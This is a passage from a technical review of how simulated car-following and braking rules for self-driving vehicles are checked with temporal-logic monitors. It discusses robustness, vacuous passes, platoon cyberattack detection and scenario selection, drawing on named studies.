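| 3 s | 8 m/s² | 9 m/s | 19 m/s | 48.5 m | 54.7 m |
| 4 s | 8 m/s² | 1 m/s | 15 m/s | 36.5 m | 39.7 m |
| 5 s | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s | 11 m/s | 23.6 m | 23.8 m |
| 6 s | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s | 7 m/s | 14.6 m | 11.8 m |
| 7 s | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s | 3 m/s | 9.6 m | 3.8 m |
| 8 s | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 8.4 m | 0.4 m |
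| 9 s | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 8.4 m | 0.4 m |

The lead vehicle starts to brake only once, at 1 s. The gap at that moment is 60 m, which is more than 58.2 m, so the rule applies. Over the next seven seconds the gap shrinks to 8.4 m but never reaches zero, so the drive passes.

The last column shows why "keep the safe distance" makes a poor invariant. From 2 s to 5 s the gap is shorter than the safe distance because the lead vehicle braked, even though the ego vehicle is responding exactly as RSS requires. A program that required the safe distance at every step would fail this drive, so a fairer rule would require the proper response instead.

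### Robustness

Besides a pass or fail, STL can give each rule a number called its robustness. The number is positive if the drive kept the rule and negative if it broke it, and its size shows by how much.

The calculation starts with the simplest parts of the rule. The robustness of "gap > 0" at one step is the gap itself, and that of "gap ≥ safe distance" is the gap minus the safe distance. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value in its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest. "If p then q" means "not p, or q", so its robustness is the larger of q's value and the negative of p's value.

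In the example, the post-condition has a robustness of 8.4 m, the smallest gap in the window. The lead vehicle either starts to brake or doesn't, so we can give that event a value of plus infinity when it happens and minus infinity otherwise. The pre-condition's value at 1 s is then 60 − 58.2 = 1.8 m, and the rule's value is the larger of −1.8 m and 8.4 m, which is 8.4 m. At every other step the rule doesn't apply and its value is infinite, so the whole drive has a robustness of 8.4 m.

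Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) explain in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* that any trace staying within this distance of the recorded one gets the same verdict. Here, an error of less than 8.4 m in the measured gap could not turn the pass into a failure.

Robustness can mislead when the drive breaks the rule. Suppose the ego vehicle takes one second to respond instead of half a second. It then needs 12.5 m more road and hits the lead vehicle. In a simple simulator that lets the two shapes overlap, the gap falls to about −4 m. But the rule's value is the larger of −1.8 and −4, which is −1.8. This value reflects how little the starting gap would have to shrink for the rule not to apply, and is unrelated to the severity of the crash.

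Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, describe the same effect in an example about requests and responses. RTAMT is an open-source library that builds monitors from STL rules. It offers an alternative measure, output robustness, which treats the system's inputs as fixed. In the example, the response falls 2 units short, and ordinary robustness is −1 while output robustness is −2. Ordinary robustness gives a vacuous pass a finite positive score that looks like a real margin, whereas output robustness gives it an infinite score.

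(A mixture of units causes similar trouble. The braking rule could require "gap > 0 until the ego vehicle has stopped", which would be closer to the original wording. Its robustness would then be the smaller of a distance and a speed, and a reader couldn't tell which of them the number was.)

### How the check itself can go wrong

A recording may end before the rule's time window does. If the recording in the example stops at 6 s, it ends with the ego vehicle 14.6 m behind the lead vehicle and still moving. The version that took a full second to respond is 6.1 m behind at that point and will crash within the next second.

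Yamaguchi and colleagues use a definition of "always" that covers only the steps in the trace, so both drives pass. If the rule includes "until the ego vehicle has stopped", both drives fail, because the ego vehicle hasn't stopped by the end of either one. Woodlief and colleagues discard a check that is unfinished when the trace ends, so it never counts as a violation. Tuncali and colleagues treat "next" at the final step as a failure.

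None of these conventions recovers the missing two seconds. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) note in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* that a rule with time limits has a definite length, and that a trace of that length is always enough to decide it. A shorter trace can leave the verdict inconclusive. A tester can avoid the problem by running the simulation for at least seven seconds after the lead vehicle last starts to brake.

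The trace can also miss events that happen between samples. If the ego vehicle is closing at 20 m/s and the program samples at 10 Hz, the gap shrinks by 2 m between samples. Suppose the gap is 1 m at one sample, and the lead vehicle then swerves out of the lane, so a different vehicle is ahead at the next sample. The trace won't show any contact that happened in between. RTAMT won't detect it either, because its discrete-time mode evaluates a rule only at the samples and its dense-time mode assumes that each value stays constant until the next sample.

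The error is much smaller in ordinary braking, because the closing speed falls to zero at the closest point. Even if the closing speed is changing at 8 m/s² at that moment, one of the 10 Hz samples is within about a centimetre of the true minimum.

Noise can make a verdict switch between pass and fail. Harper and colleagues applied four assertions to a video of a real overtake in which an oncoming car suddenly appeared from behind a dip and a bend. They estimated distances from the width of each vehicle in the image. About six seconds into the manoeuvre, the verdicts changed from pass to fail, but they returned to pass for a few frames because of light rain and the small size of the oncoming car in the image. A tester could ignore any change that lasts only a few frames, but would then miss real violations that are just as short.

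*SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) handles noise with probabilities. Its monitor, also called SENTIL, estimates a sensor's error by comparing past readings with the true values. It then generates many traces that could have produced the current reading, checks the rule on each and calculates the share that pass. A tester can then require, for example, a 99% chance of no collision in the next ten seconds. During a 15-minute simulated drive, that chance fell to 94% at a congested intersection while the car was still within its fixed limit for sideways error.

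### Keeping track of the lead vehicle

The lead vehicle can change during a drive, so a following rule has to refer to a particular vehicle. Woodlief and colleagues give the example of an ego vehicle that is too close to a van, changes lanes, and is then too close to a car. It has been too close to a vehicle for two steps in a row, but not to the same vehicle, so it hasn't followed either one. An earlier monitoring method would wrongly report a violation because it recorded only whether the ego vehicle was too close to anything.

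Their own language, SceneFlow, describes each moment of a drive as a scene graph. This is a network in which the nodes are vehicles, lanes and other objects, and the links are relations such as "is in" or "too close". A variable in a SceneFlow rule refers to the same vehicle throughout the trace, and the program tries the rule with each vehicle in turn. In rough terms, their following rule says that if a car gets too close behind a moving vehicle in its lane, it must not stay too close to that vehicle for more than a set time. (As they wrote it, the rule needs a step at which the car was not yet too close, so it can't catch a car that is tailgating from the first step of the recording.)

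Woodlief and colleagues went through all 207 sections of Virginia's traffic regulations to see how many SceneFlow could cover. They judged that 114 apply to self-driving cars and that SceneFlow can express 110 of these, compared with 87 for the earlier method. The other four, such as the ban on reckless driving, are too vague. The researchers wrote out only eight of the rules in full, and they counted a section as expressible even if a term like "too close" still had to be defined.

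They checked the eight rules in CARLA, using exact positions from the simulator. For the car-following rule, they tried limits of 0.5 s and 2.5 s. In three pre-recorded drives, the ego vehicle broke the 0.5 s version three times and never broke the 2.5 s version. They consider 0.5 s unreasonably strict and included it to show that the check could detect violations. In 30 test runs, three research driving systems never broke the car-following rule, but they failed 34 times to give way to a vehicle that had reached an intersection first.

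### Checking live or afterwards

Harper and colleagues suggest that a live check could stop the simulation after a serious violation, warn the operator, or mark the log and let the simulation continue. They ran all their own simulation checks after each simulated drive had finished. A check run at that point can use the whole trace, and the tester can repeat it with a different threshold without simulating the drive again.

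When a rule refers to future events, a live monitor has to wait for the data. RTAMT therefore rewrites the rule to refer to the past and gives the verdict at the end of the time window. The braking rule becomes "if the lead vehicle started to brake 7 s ago with enough room behind it, the gap has been above zero ever since". In the example, the lead vehicle brakes at 1 s, so the verdict arrives at 8 s.

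An automaton like those in SceneFlow can report a violation as soon as no later event could undo it, but for the braking rule that is the moment of the crash. An earlier warning requires either a prediction or a stricter rule, perhaps one derived from a proof. Lindemann and colleagues predict the rest of the drive and calculate how far the predicted robustness can be trusted. *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated data to learn short STL formulas that predict violations from sensor readings.

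Live monitors also have to run in real time. With all their rules running in parallel, Woodlief and colleagues checked 99.6% of scenes within the half-second available for each. The slowest scene took more than 13 s, because checking takes longer when there are more vehicles and other objects.

Quansah and Bonnah compared the speed and memory use of SENTIL and RTAMT on five STL rules, using signals of 100,000 samples. The two tools calculated the same robustness values. RTAMT took 280 to 941 milliseconds per rule, and SENTIL took 8 to 17 milliseconds. RTAMT's memory use rose by 0.5 to 6.8 MB, and SENTIL's rose by no more than 0.5 MB.

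SENTIL saves memory by keeping only the samples that could still affect the result. To find the smallest gap in the last seven seconds, it discards an old value as soon as a smaller one arrives, because the old value can no longer be the minimum. While the ego vehicle is closing in, as it does from 1 s to 8 s in the example, SENTIL stores only one value.

According to Quansah and Bonnah, RTAMT stores the entire signal history, so its memory use grows throughout the drive. This is hard to reconcile with Yamaguchi and colleagues, who developed RTAMT and report that its discrete-time monitors need only limited computing resources. The two descriptions may refer to different modes, since RTAMT's offline monitor loads the whole trace at once and its online monitor processes it in pieces. The memory measurements can't settle the question because all the traces were the same length.

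The evidence about SENTIL's own memory use is better. Quansah and Bonnah ran it for two hours on a small, cheap computer in a real car. It checked 60 rules 85 times a second without missing a deadline, and its memory use stayed at 12.3 MB.

The difference in speed between the tools hardly matters when checking a simulated drive after it ends. A ten-minute drive sampled at 10 Hz has 6,000 steps, and RTAMT processed 10,000 in less than a tenth of a second. Speed matters much more in a live check. Quansah and Bonnah connected both monitors to a simulated car that produced 500 readings a second. SENTIL typically took 0.64 milliseconds per reading and RTAMT took 47, so they had to reduce RTAMT's input to 20 readings a second. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the gap shrinks by 4 cm between readings at the full rate and by 1 m at the reduced rate.

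## What have experiments with such checks in simulated following found?

A check's usefulness depends on how well its rule is chosen, and published experiments differ a lot in this respect. In a 2017 study, Riaz and Niazi simulated a car with an artificial fear level. They wrote their rules explicitly as pre-conditions and post-conditions, reported that all of them held, and printed enough data for a reader to repeat some of the checks by hand.

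### A car with a fear level

Two cars drive one behind the other in a NetLogo simulation. The ego vehicle's controller uses 25 fuzzy rules to estimate how likely an accident is from the car's speed and the gap between the cars. For example, one rule gives a very high likelihood when the gap is small and the speed is high. The controller combines this likelihood with two other variables, including how undesirable an accident would be, to produce a fear level, which the results show on a scale from 0 to 100. High fear should make the car slow down.

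Riaz and Niazi checked the car with a Virtual Overlay Multi-Agent System (VOMAS), a set of extra software agents that watch a simulation and log any broken condition (Niazi, Hussain and Kolberg, 2017, *Verification & Validation of Agent Based Simulations using the VOMAS*). In a simulation of wolves and sheep, for instance, the condition might be that the wolves never die out. The programmer chooses the conditions with an expert on the subject.

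For the car, the conditions came in four pairs:

| Name | Pre-condition | Post-condition |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant 1, type A | The gap is very small | The ego vehicle's fear is high or very high |
| Invariant 1, type B | The gap is decreasing | The ego vehicle's fear is increasing accordingly |
| Invariant 2 | The ego vehicle is successfully reacting to a rear-end collision threat, with the agent's short reaction time | The agent needs a shorter stopping sight distance than a human driver |
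| Invariant 3 | The ego vehicle is successfully reacting to an overtaking collision threat, with the agent's short reaction time | The agent needs a shorter overtaking sight distance than a human driver |

The agent's reaction time was 0.4397 s and the human driver's was 3.8085 s. Riaz and Niazi took both values from an earlier paper on the same kind of agent.

Six tests of type A started with the cars close together and the ego vehicle moving at 10, 60 or 90 mph. Each test lasted 100 time steps and was repeated 50 times. Five tests of type B started with the cars farther apart. For invariant 2, 12 experiments compared stopping distances at different speeds.

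### High fear and a shrinking gap

The table shows part of the third type A test, in which the ego vehicle started at 60 mph. The speeds are calculated from the required stopping distances.

| Speed | Gap | Required stopping distance | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | 287 feet | 383 feet | 76 |
| 75 mph | 371 feet | 587 feet | 76 |
| 96 mph | 366 feet | 945 feet | 76 |
| 100 mph | 339 feet | 1,023 feet | 76 |
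| 100 mph | 227 feet | 1,023 feet | 76 |

Riaz and Niazi give distances a hundred times smaller than the stopping distance formula does. In the last row, for example, they list a gap of 2.27 feet and a required distance of 10.23 feet. Their figures match the formula only if one unit is 100 feet, which is the scale of their simulated world. At 60 mph, the formula gives 384 feet for the agent.

A fear level of 76 counts as very high, so the rule passes in every row. But while its fear level stayed very high, the ego vehicle accelerated from 60 mph to about 100 mph, its top speed, and kept that speed as the gap shrank. The rule would still have passed if the car had hit the vehicle ahead, because the post-condition checks a number inside the controller, not the car's movement.

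(A gap shorter than the stopping sight distance isn't always dangerous, and 227 feet at 100 mph is a time headway of about 1.5 s. But none of the four post-conditions mentions a collision or a minimum gap, so the checks can't tell us whether this drive was safe.)

Riaz and Niazi also never define "very small". If it means less than 300 feet, fear is high or very high in every printed row where the rule applies. If it means less than 500 feet, the rule fails in the first two tests, where the gaps are 438 and 447 feet and the fear level is 49, which they call medium.

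The type B rule has mixed results. In the fourth test, the gap falls from 2,402 to 1,159 feet over five printed rows, and the fear level rises each time, from 6 to 49. In three other tests, fear sometimes stays the same while the gap falls, which breaks the rule as written. In one of them, the gap drops from 2,535 to 2,032 feet and fear stays at 6. This is probably because the fear level takes only a few separate values, so a change in the gap doesn't always change it. In the remaining test, the gap never falls from one printed row to the next, so those rows satisfy the rule without testing it.

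The data do show, however, that whenever the gap shrinks from one printed row to the next, the fear level rises or stays the same. The fear model therefore responds broadly as its designers intended, and Riaz and Niazi saw a similar response when they installed it in a prototype vehicle and drove towards an obstacle. The fear checks are reasonable as verification, which Niazi and colleagues describe as basically debugging and distinguish from validation, which means checking whether a model represents the real system.

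### A comparison with only one possible result

Invariant 2 seems more closely related to safety because it concerns stopping distances. Riaz and Niazi report that at 50 mph the agent needs 277.184 feet to stop, 247.6 feet less than the 524.790 feet a human driver needs.

Both figures come from the stopping distance formula, with the same speed and the same deceleration. The braking distances are therefore equal and cancel when we subtract one total from the other. Only the distances covered during the two reaction times are left:

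1.47 × 50 × (3.8085 − 0.4397) = 1.47 × 50 × 3.3688 = 247.6 feet

This is exactly the reported difference. The same calculation at 15 mph gives 74.3 feet, which also matches. (The formula as printed gives 272.3 and 519.9 feet at 50 mph. Both reported figures are 4.9 feet longer, perhaps because the program used a slightly different constant for braking, but this doesn't affect the difference.)

In this formula, whoever has the shorter reaction time has the shorter stopping distance at any speed. Since Riaz and Niazi entered the reaction times themselves, the post-condition would have held whatever the simulated car did.

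The pre-condition adds to the problem because it requires the ego vehicle to be "successfully reacting" to the threat. If the car brakes too late and crashes, the run arguably doesn't meet this requirement and so would pass vacuously. Invariant 3, on overtaking, has the same problem.

The size of the agent's advantage depends on assuming that the human driver reacts unusually slowly. The American drivers that Savolainen and colleagues studied took 1.3 s on average to react in crashes and near-crashes. With that reaction time, the advantage at 50 mph shrinks from 248 feet to 63 feet.

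Niazi's *Towards A Novel Unified Framework for Developing Formal, Network and Validated Agent-Based* describes VOMAS's method for testing the rules themselves. The tester removes one pre-condition, varies the other inputs, and looks for cases where the post-condition no longer holds. When the tester puts the pre-condition back, those cases should disappear.

Invariant 2 would pass this test easily. If we change the agent's reaction time from 0.4397 s to 4 s, it needs more distance than the human driver, and if we change it back, it needs less. So the procedure can show that a pre-condition matters, but it doesn't detect when the post-condition follows from that pre-condition by arithmetic alone.

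### What a good rule needs

These problems suggest four tests for a rule:

- A bad controller must be able to break it while the pre-condition holds. Invariant 2 fails this test.
- The post-condition should concern behaviour that an outside observer could measure, such as the gap or the speed. A fear level doesn't qualify.
- The tester should fix the thresholds before looking at the results. "Very small" leaves the choice until afterwards.
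- The checker should be independent of the controller, so that one mistake can't affect both.

Independence is also a problem in Riaz and Niazi's simulation, because the ego vehicle is itself the VOMAS agent and computes both its own fear level and its own required distance. Niazi's framework permits this, since checking agents can either belong to the simulated system or only observe it. But if the car misjudges the gap, its fear level and the check may both be wrong in the same way.

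The braking rule would do better in the same simulation. The tester would publish the values behind the safe distance, use NetLogo to measure the gap from the cars' true positions, and require the gap to stay above zero until the ego vehicle stops. A controller that sped up while its fear was high could then fail the check.

### Finding out whether a rule can fail

Making the rule stricter until a check fails is an easy way to show that the check can fail. Kenwright, Roop and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated emergency stop in *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL*. Both cars start at 20 m/s, 26 m apart, and after 3 s the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². The ego car's controller aims for a gap of 6 m plus the distance the car travels in one second.

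One of their rules requires that, from any moment in the drive, the gap will soon be at least 6 m for four time steps in a row. The monitor found no violation. They then wrote a version that required 10 m for two steps in a row. The gap fell below 10 m at 5.5 s and stayed there. The monitor reported a violation 1.5 s later, at 7 s, because the rule gives the car some time to recover.

This shows that the monitor can detect a short gap, but the 6 m result is weaker evidence about the controller. Six metres is also the gap the controller aims for at a standstill, and the ego vehicle stopped exactly 6 m behind the lead vehicle, so the drive passed with no margin. The experiment also covered only one braking manoeuvre.

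(Their monitor has three possible verdicts: true, false and unknown. The 6 m rule applies to a drive with no fixed end, so no finite recording can prove it true. The verdict stayed at "unknown", meaning that the monitor had found no violation so far. A plain "pass" would have hidden this.)

A demonstration is more useful when its rule separates a good controller from a bad one. *Runtime Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems in CARLA* (Zapridou, Bartocci and Katsaros, 2020) tested adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows down behind a slower vehicle. Two cars drove through a simulated town with junctions, stop signs and traffic lights. At every 0.05 s step, a monitor built with RTAMT subtracted the RSS safe distance from the actual gap. A negative result meant that the car had broken the rule.

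Zapridou and colleagues tried two settings of the PID controller for the throttle and brake. With the first, the ego vehicle broke the rule for more than 300 steps, or over 15 s, while it waited at a red light. With the second, it broke the rule only slightly at the same light and quickly recovered. The light stayed red for slightly different times in the two drives, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but they saw the same pattern in other, similar drives and kept the second setting.

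The check led to a design decision here, which was possible because the controller could break the rule. Robustness also helped. Both settings failed the check, so a pass/fail verdict would not have distinguished them, but the size and duration of the violations did.

The 15 s violation at the red light is odd, though, because with the parameters used, the formula gives a safe distance of only about 2 cm when both cars are standing still. The ego vehicle must have been almost touching the car in front or still creeping forward, unless the sensor measured the gap incorrectly. The robustness value doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a tester would have to check the recorded positions and speeds.

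### Looking at the vehicle from outside

Zizyte and colleagues' tests of robots and vehicles show why the rule should concern outward behaviour. None of the systems they tested was a car-following controller, but the bugs they found would matter in one. In ArduPilot, an open-source drone platform, the speeds in the x and y directions each stayed below the limit while the drone's overall speed exceeded it. For example, with a limit of 5 m/s, a drone moving at 4 m/s in both directions passes both checks, but its actual speed is 5.7 m/s.

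In several systems, Zizyte and colleagues also caused speeding violations by sending a negative speed or a value that wasn't a number. They suspect that the software compared the commanded speed with the limit naively. A command of −50 m/s is numerically below any positive limit, so it would pass such a comparison. A monitor that measures the vehicle's actual speed will still detect the violation.

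They also found that the arm of a robot designed to assist people could hit the robot's own body. They reported this to the developers, who did not fix it. The collision later happened in use and damaged the tool at the end of the arm beyond repair. A single case can't show how often a simulated or replayed violation predicts a real one.

### Where the thresholds come from

Of the proprietary systems that Zizyte and colleagues describe, only the unmanned ground vehicle came with a safety specification. For the open-source systems, they took limits on speed and joint angle from the documentation. Where they found no limit, they estimated one from normal behaviour. For example, they might flag a pause between messages that lasted three times as long as the longest normal pause. One of their estimated timing limits led them to possible infinite loops in the ground vehicle's software.

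Testers can therefore find real bugs with an estimated threshold, but they still have to check whether each violation matters. A limit from the documentation is easier to defend because the developers chose it before the test.

Zapridou and colleagues took their acceleration and braking limits from car manufacturers' specifications, but set the response time to the length of one simulation step, 0.05 s. At 10 m/s, their values give a safe distance of about 14 m, while a response time of 0.5 s would give about 28 m. Their controller tries to follow as closely as the safe distance allows, so a monitor with the longer response time would probably have reported many more violations.

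Zapridou and colleagues also used a rule that the lead vehicle should not be more than 1.5 m/s faster than the ego vehicle, unless the lead vehicle was far ahead or the ego vehicle had slowed down for a stop sign or a red light. Despite the second exception, the monitor reported violations after stop signs and lights because the ego vehicle set off later than the lead vehicle. They concluded that these ordinary delays did not invalidate the system.

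They are probably right that setting off late does no harm. But if a tester can excuse violations after seeing them, a failure no longer means much. It would be better to extend the exception to the seconds after the car sets off and rerun the test.

Researchers can also fit both the thresholds and the rules to simulated data. FORESEEN, an Italian research project coordinated by the University of Pisa, did this to detect cyberattacks on a platoon, a line of cars that follow one another closely and share data by radio. According to its *Deliverable D5.1* (2026), a program first replaced measurements with labels such as "low" and "critically low". For speed and acceleration, it set the boundaries between labels at percentiles of reference drives. The researchers then compared a normal drive with an attacked one, wrote a rule that seemed to separate them, tried it on new pairs of drives, and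 changed it if it didn't work.

This is a sensible way to build a detector, but the results will tend to look better than they would on new attacks unless the researchers kept some drives out of the tuning and scored the rules only on those.

### A platoon under attack

The FORESEEN platoon had a leader and two followers, car 1 and car 2. Its main distance rule is that the gap must not stay low or critically low for two seconds. A stricter test for danger counts only critically low gaps. Another rule forbids car 1 to keep accelerating hard while its gap is critically low. The researchers checked the rules with a model checker, but gave it a model of one recorded drive at a time, so each result applies only to that drive.

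FORESEEN's *Deliverable D5.2* (2026) reports results for 96 normal drives and 1,056 attacked ones. Some attacks added a slow or fast oscillation, or both, to the position, speed and acceleration that a car reported. Others changed the acceleration command inside car 1. The table gives the percentage of drives in which each rule held.

| Attack | Car 1: gap not low (radar) | Car 1: gap not critically low (radar) | Car 1: no hard acceleration at a critically low gap | Car 2: gap not critically low (radar) | Car 2: gap not critically low (GPS) |
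|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Car 1's sensors, slow | 63% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Car 1's sensors, fast | 42% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Car 1's sensors, both | 63% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Car 1's command, multiplied | 48% | 94% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Car 1's command, constant added | 0% | 1% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Leader's sensors, slow | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99% | 99% |
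| Leader's sensors, fast | 36% | 73% | 78% | 85% | 85% |
| Leader's sensors, both | 0% | 0% | 0% | 89% | 89% |

Adding a constant to car 1's acceleration command, for example, kept the car critically close to the leader for at least two seconds in 99% of drives. The rules detect this attack easily but are much worse at detecting a fast oscillation in car 1's sensors, which never brought either follower critically close for that long.

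Some rules, several of which also included a condition on whether the gap was opening, held in all 1,152 drives. FORESEEN concludes that they are too conservative to be of practical use as detectors. Testing a rule on drives that ought to break it is worthwhile, because these rules would have looked perfect on normal drives alone.

The main distance rule often raises alarms in normal drives. FORESEEN ranks the radar version for car 1 as the best detector overall, partly because only 4.6% of its alarms were false. But the experiment had 11 attacked drives for every normal one, so most alarms were bound to be true. The rule raised an alarm in 74% of attacked drives and 40% of normal ones. At these rates, if only one drive in a hundred were attacked, about 98% of its alarms would be false.

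The critically low version raised an alarm in 51% of attacked drives and in one of the 96 normal drives. If one drive in a hundred were attacked, about two thirds of its alarms would be false. This is far better, but the estimate is imprecise because it rests on a single false alarm.

When the main rule flags a gap that stays low for two seconds during a normal drive, that is a false alarm for someone looking for attacks, but it might be a real fault for someone testing the controller. FORESEEN attributes these cases to normal variation around the safety margin, which is plausible for cars that are meant to drive close together. If that is right, a low gap isn't necessarily unsafe, and a tester who wants to judge safety needs a threshold based on braking distances.

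The length of the simulation also mattered. In one drive, the attack began after about 60 s, but car 1 did not break the critically low rule until 138 s. The platoon became unsafe gradually, so a simulation that ended after two minutes would have recorded a pass.

### Checking with a separate measurement

A check that uses the same data as the controller can miss that a car is too close, as the last two columns of the table show. In the slow attack on car 1's sensors, car 1 reported a false position. The platoon's control system and the GPS version of the rule both used the reported GPS positions to work out the gap between car 1 and car 2. The GPS check did not detect car 2 staying critically close for two seconds in any of the 96 drives, although car 2's radar showed this happening in all of them.

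The radar worked as an independent check only because the researchers did not attack it and the control system did not use it. An attacker who could also falsify the radar might deceive both checks.

Zapridou and colleagues' monitor ran as separate code while simulated time stood still, so it could not disturb the drive. However, it was not fully independent, because the controller used the same safe distance to choose its target speed. If wrong assumptions about braking rates made that distance too short, the controller would follow too closely and the monitor would not detect it. A tester can reduce the risk of such shared errors by choosing the monitor's parameters separately and by calculating the gap from the vehicles' true positions in the simulator instead of from their sensors.

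## How are scenarios chosen so that the rule is put to the test?

A monitor can check only the situations that arise in the simulation, so someone has to decide how fast the vehicles travel, how far apart they start and what the lead vehicle does. A scenario describes such a situation and how it develops. In scenario-based testing, the verdict comes from applying the rule to the situation that the scenario sets up.

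### From a description to a single run

Researchers often describe scenarios at three levels of detail, a classification that Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling*, credit to Menzel and colleagues. For a braking lead vehicle, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional | The ego vehicle is following another vehicle, which brakes |
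| Logical | Both vehicles travel at the same speed, between 10 and 35 m/s, with a gap of 10 to 100 m, and the lead vehicle brakes at 2 to 8 m/s² |
| Concrete | Both vehicles travel at 25 m/s with a gap of 60 m, and the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² |

A simulator can run only concrete scenarios, so the tester has to pick values from the ranges. For example, steps of 5 m/s for speed, 10 m for the gap and 1 m/s² for the braking rate give 6 × 10 × 7 = 420 runs, which seem to cover the logical scenario thoroughly.

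The braking rule applies only when the gap is at least the safe distance. With the parameters from the earlier 58 m example, the safe distance rises from 14 m at 10 m/s to 103 m at 35 m/s. If the lead vehicle brakes as soon as the run begins, the rule applies in 217 of the 420 runs. In the other 203, including every run at 35 m/s, the ego vehicle passes the check however it drives.

### Passes that contain no test

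A rule of the form "if A then B" is broken only when A is true and B is false, so a program that evaluates it correctly will report a pass for every run in which A never happens, including these 203. If the tester had simulated only the speed of 35 m/s, all 70 runs would have passed without testing the controller.

Setting each starting gap to the safe distance plus a margin solves this problem if the lead vehicle brakes at once. If it first drives steadily for half a minute, the controller has time to change the gap. A car that uses the Intelligent Driver Model with the typical values given earlier settles about 48 m behind a lead vehicle doing 25 m/s. This is less than the safe distance of 58 m, so the rule would stop applying before the braking began, however long the starting gap was.

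A vacuous pass sometimes reflects good driving. The car-following rule written by Woodlief and colleagues applies only once the ego vehicle gets too close to a vehicle ahead, and a careful controller may never get that close. The tester needs to know why the pre-condition was never met. At a minimum, a test report should give separate counts for runs in which the rule applied and runs in which it did not.

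### Checking whether the scenario happened

In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta use a monitor that checks after each run whether the drive kept the safety rule and whether the planned scenario took place. A pass in the planned scenario is a relevant pass, and a failure there is a relevant failure. The tester also sees passes and failures from other situations, but these don't count towards coverage, the share of planned situations that the tests have reached.

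Goyal and colleagues use scenarios with the ego vehicle and two other cars on a highway. They divide the road around the ego vehicle into a three-by-three grid with the ego vehicle in the middle, so each of the other cars can be in any of eight cells. A scenario consists of one arrangement of the two cars followed by another. For example, one car might start ahead on the left and the other alongside on the right, and both might end up ahead of the ego vehicle in its lane. With 64 possible arrangements at each of the two moments, there are 4,096 scenarios, from which they selected 144.

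To find out how the cars could get from one arrangement to the other, they give a model checker a simple model of the traffic and ask it to prove that the scenario can never happen. If the scenario is possible, the model checker finds a counterexample, a second-by-second plan for making it happen. They then turn each plan into 12 concrete scenarios for the CARLA simulator by combining four kinds of weather with three starting positions.

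The tests used four driving agents from CARLA's public competition, none of which drives faster than 5 m/s. All four are built to stay in their lane and follow slower vehicles, although LAV sometimes changed lanes erratically at the start. A crash in the table means the ego vehicle hit a vehicle ahead of it in its lane.

| Agent | Total runs | Runs that followed the scenario | Crashes in those runs | Crashes in all runs | Runs that missed the destination |
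|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 1,728 | 816 | 81 | 253 | 229 |
| TCP | 1,728 | 235 | 1 | 19 | 1,020 |
| TF++ | 1,728 | 610 | 85 | 228 | 230 |
| LAV | 1,728 | 231 | 18 | 222 | 743 |

TCP had by far the lowest crash rate, with 19 crashes in 1,728 runs, but it braked to a standstill whenever another car approached in the next lane, so most of the planned situations never developed. Only 234 of its 1,709 crash-free runs followed their scenario. TCP still had the lowest crash rate among runs that followed their scenario, but that comparison rests on far fewer than 1,728 runs.

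The table also shows why a tester should keep the runs that did not follow their scenario. These runs account for 537 of the 722 crashes across the four agents. A pass in an unplanned situation is less informative, but a crash there still breaks the rule "never hit the vehicle ahead", because that rule has no pre-condition.

It is less clear whether the ego vehicle could have avoided those crashes. In the model checker's version of the traffic, cars in the same lane always stay more than 7 m apart. In CARLA, the other cars followed a fixed script and changed lanes regardless of where the ego vehicle was. Interfuser and TF++ crashed much more often when the other cars started 4 m behind, and Goyal and colleagues attribute this, for Interfuser, to closer cut-ins. One crash they examined does look like a fault in the agent, because Interfuser was still applying 75% throttle and no brake when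 the other car was already in its lane, and it braked only after the impact.

### Covering the different ways a rule can apply

A fixed script breaks easily because the tester doesn't control the ego vehicle. In Goyal and colleagues' runs, the other cars could miss their cells if the ego vehicle drove just 1 m/s faster or slower than planned. Saha and colleagues' method, STADA, instead makes the other vehicles respond to the ego vehicle. Vehicles ahead of it slow down and vehicles behind it speed up, with larger changes at greater distances, so the traffic stays close enough for the rules to matter.

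STADA also works backwards from the rule. It lists the different ways the pre-condition can become true, which Saha and colleagues call configurations. The pre-condition for close following compares two consecutive time steps. At the second, the ego vehicle is too close to a moving vehicle, in the same lane and behind it. At the first, at least one of those three conditions is false.

Three conditions can be true or false in eight combinations. All three are true in only one of these, so the other seven satisfy the first step. Saha and colleagues judge four of the seven physically possible. In one, the ego vehicle catches up with a slower vehicle in its lane. In another, a vehicle that is already close moves over from the next lane. A set of tests could include hundreds of the first kind and none of the second.

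For each configuration, the program then builds simulations in several steps:

1. It draws a graph of the vehicles and lanes involved, and labels each relation between them with the time at which it must hold, such as "initially" or "eventually". It discards contradictions, such as a vehicle that is both ahead of and behind another, and removes duplicates.
2. It converts the initial relations into constraints on positions. "Near", for instance, becomes a distance of 10 to 16 m. A scene-generation tool called Scenic then finds a place on the map that satisfies them.
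3. It picks a destination for each vehicle that fits the later relations, lists several short routes there, and chooses routes that differ as much as possible from those already selected.
4. It runs the simulation with the driving agent in control of the ego vehicle and checks whether the pre-condition came true.

Saha and colleagues tried STADA on rules from Virginia's traffic code. They used 20 graphs, with two scenes per graph and two sets of paths per scene, which made 80 simulations in CARLA at 20 time steps a second. They repeated the experiment with two driving agents, Interfuser and Transfuser++, and compared STADA with three other ways of producing tests. The first placed vehicles at random, the second did the same with ten times as many vehicles, and the third used a language model to write the scene from a description.

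The table gives the number of physically possible configurations that each method reached. Where the two agents gave different results, it shows both.

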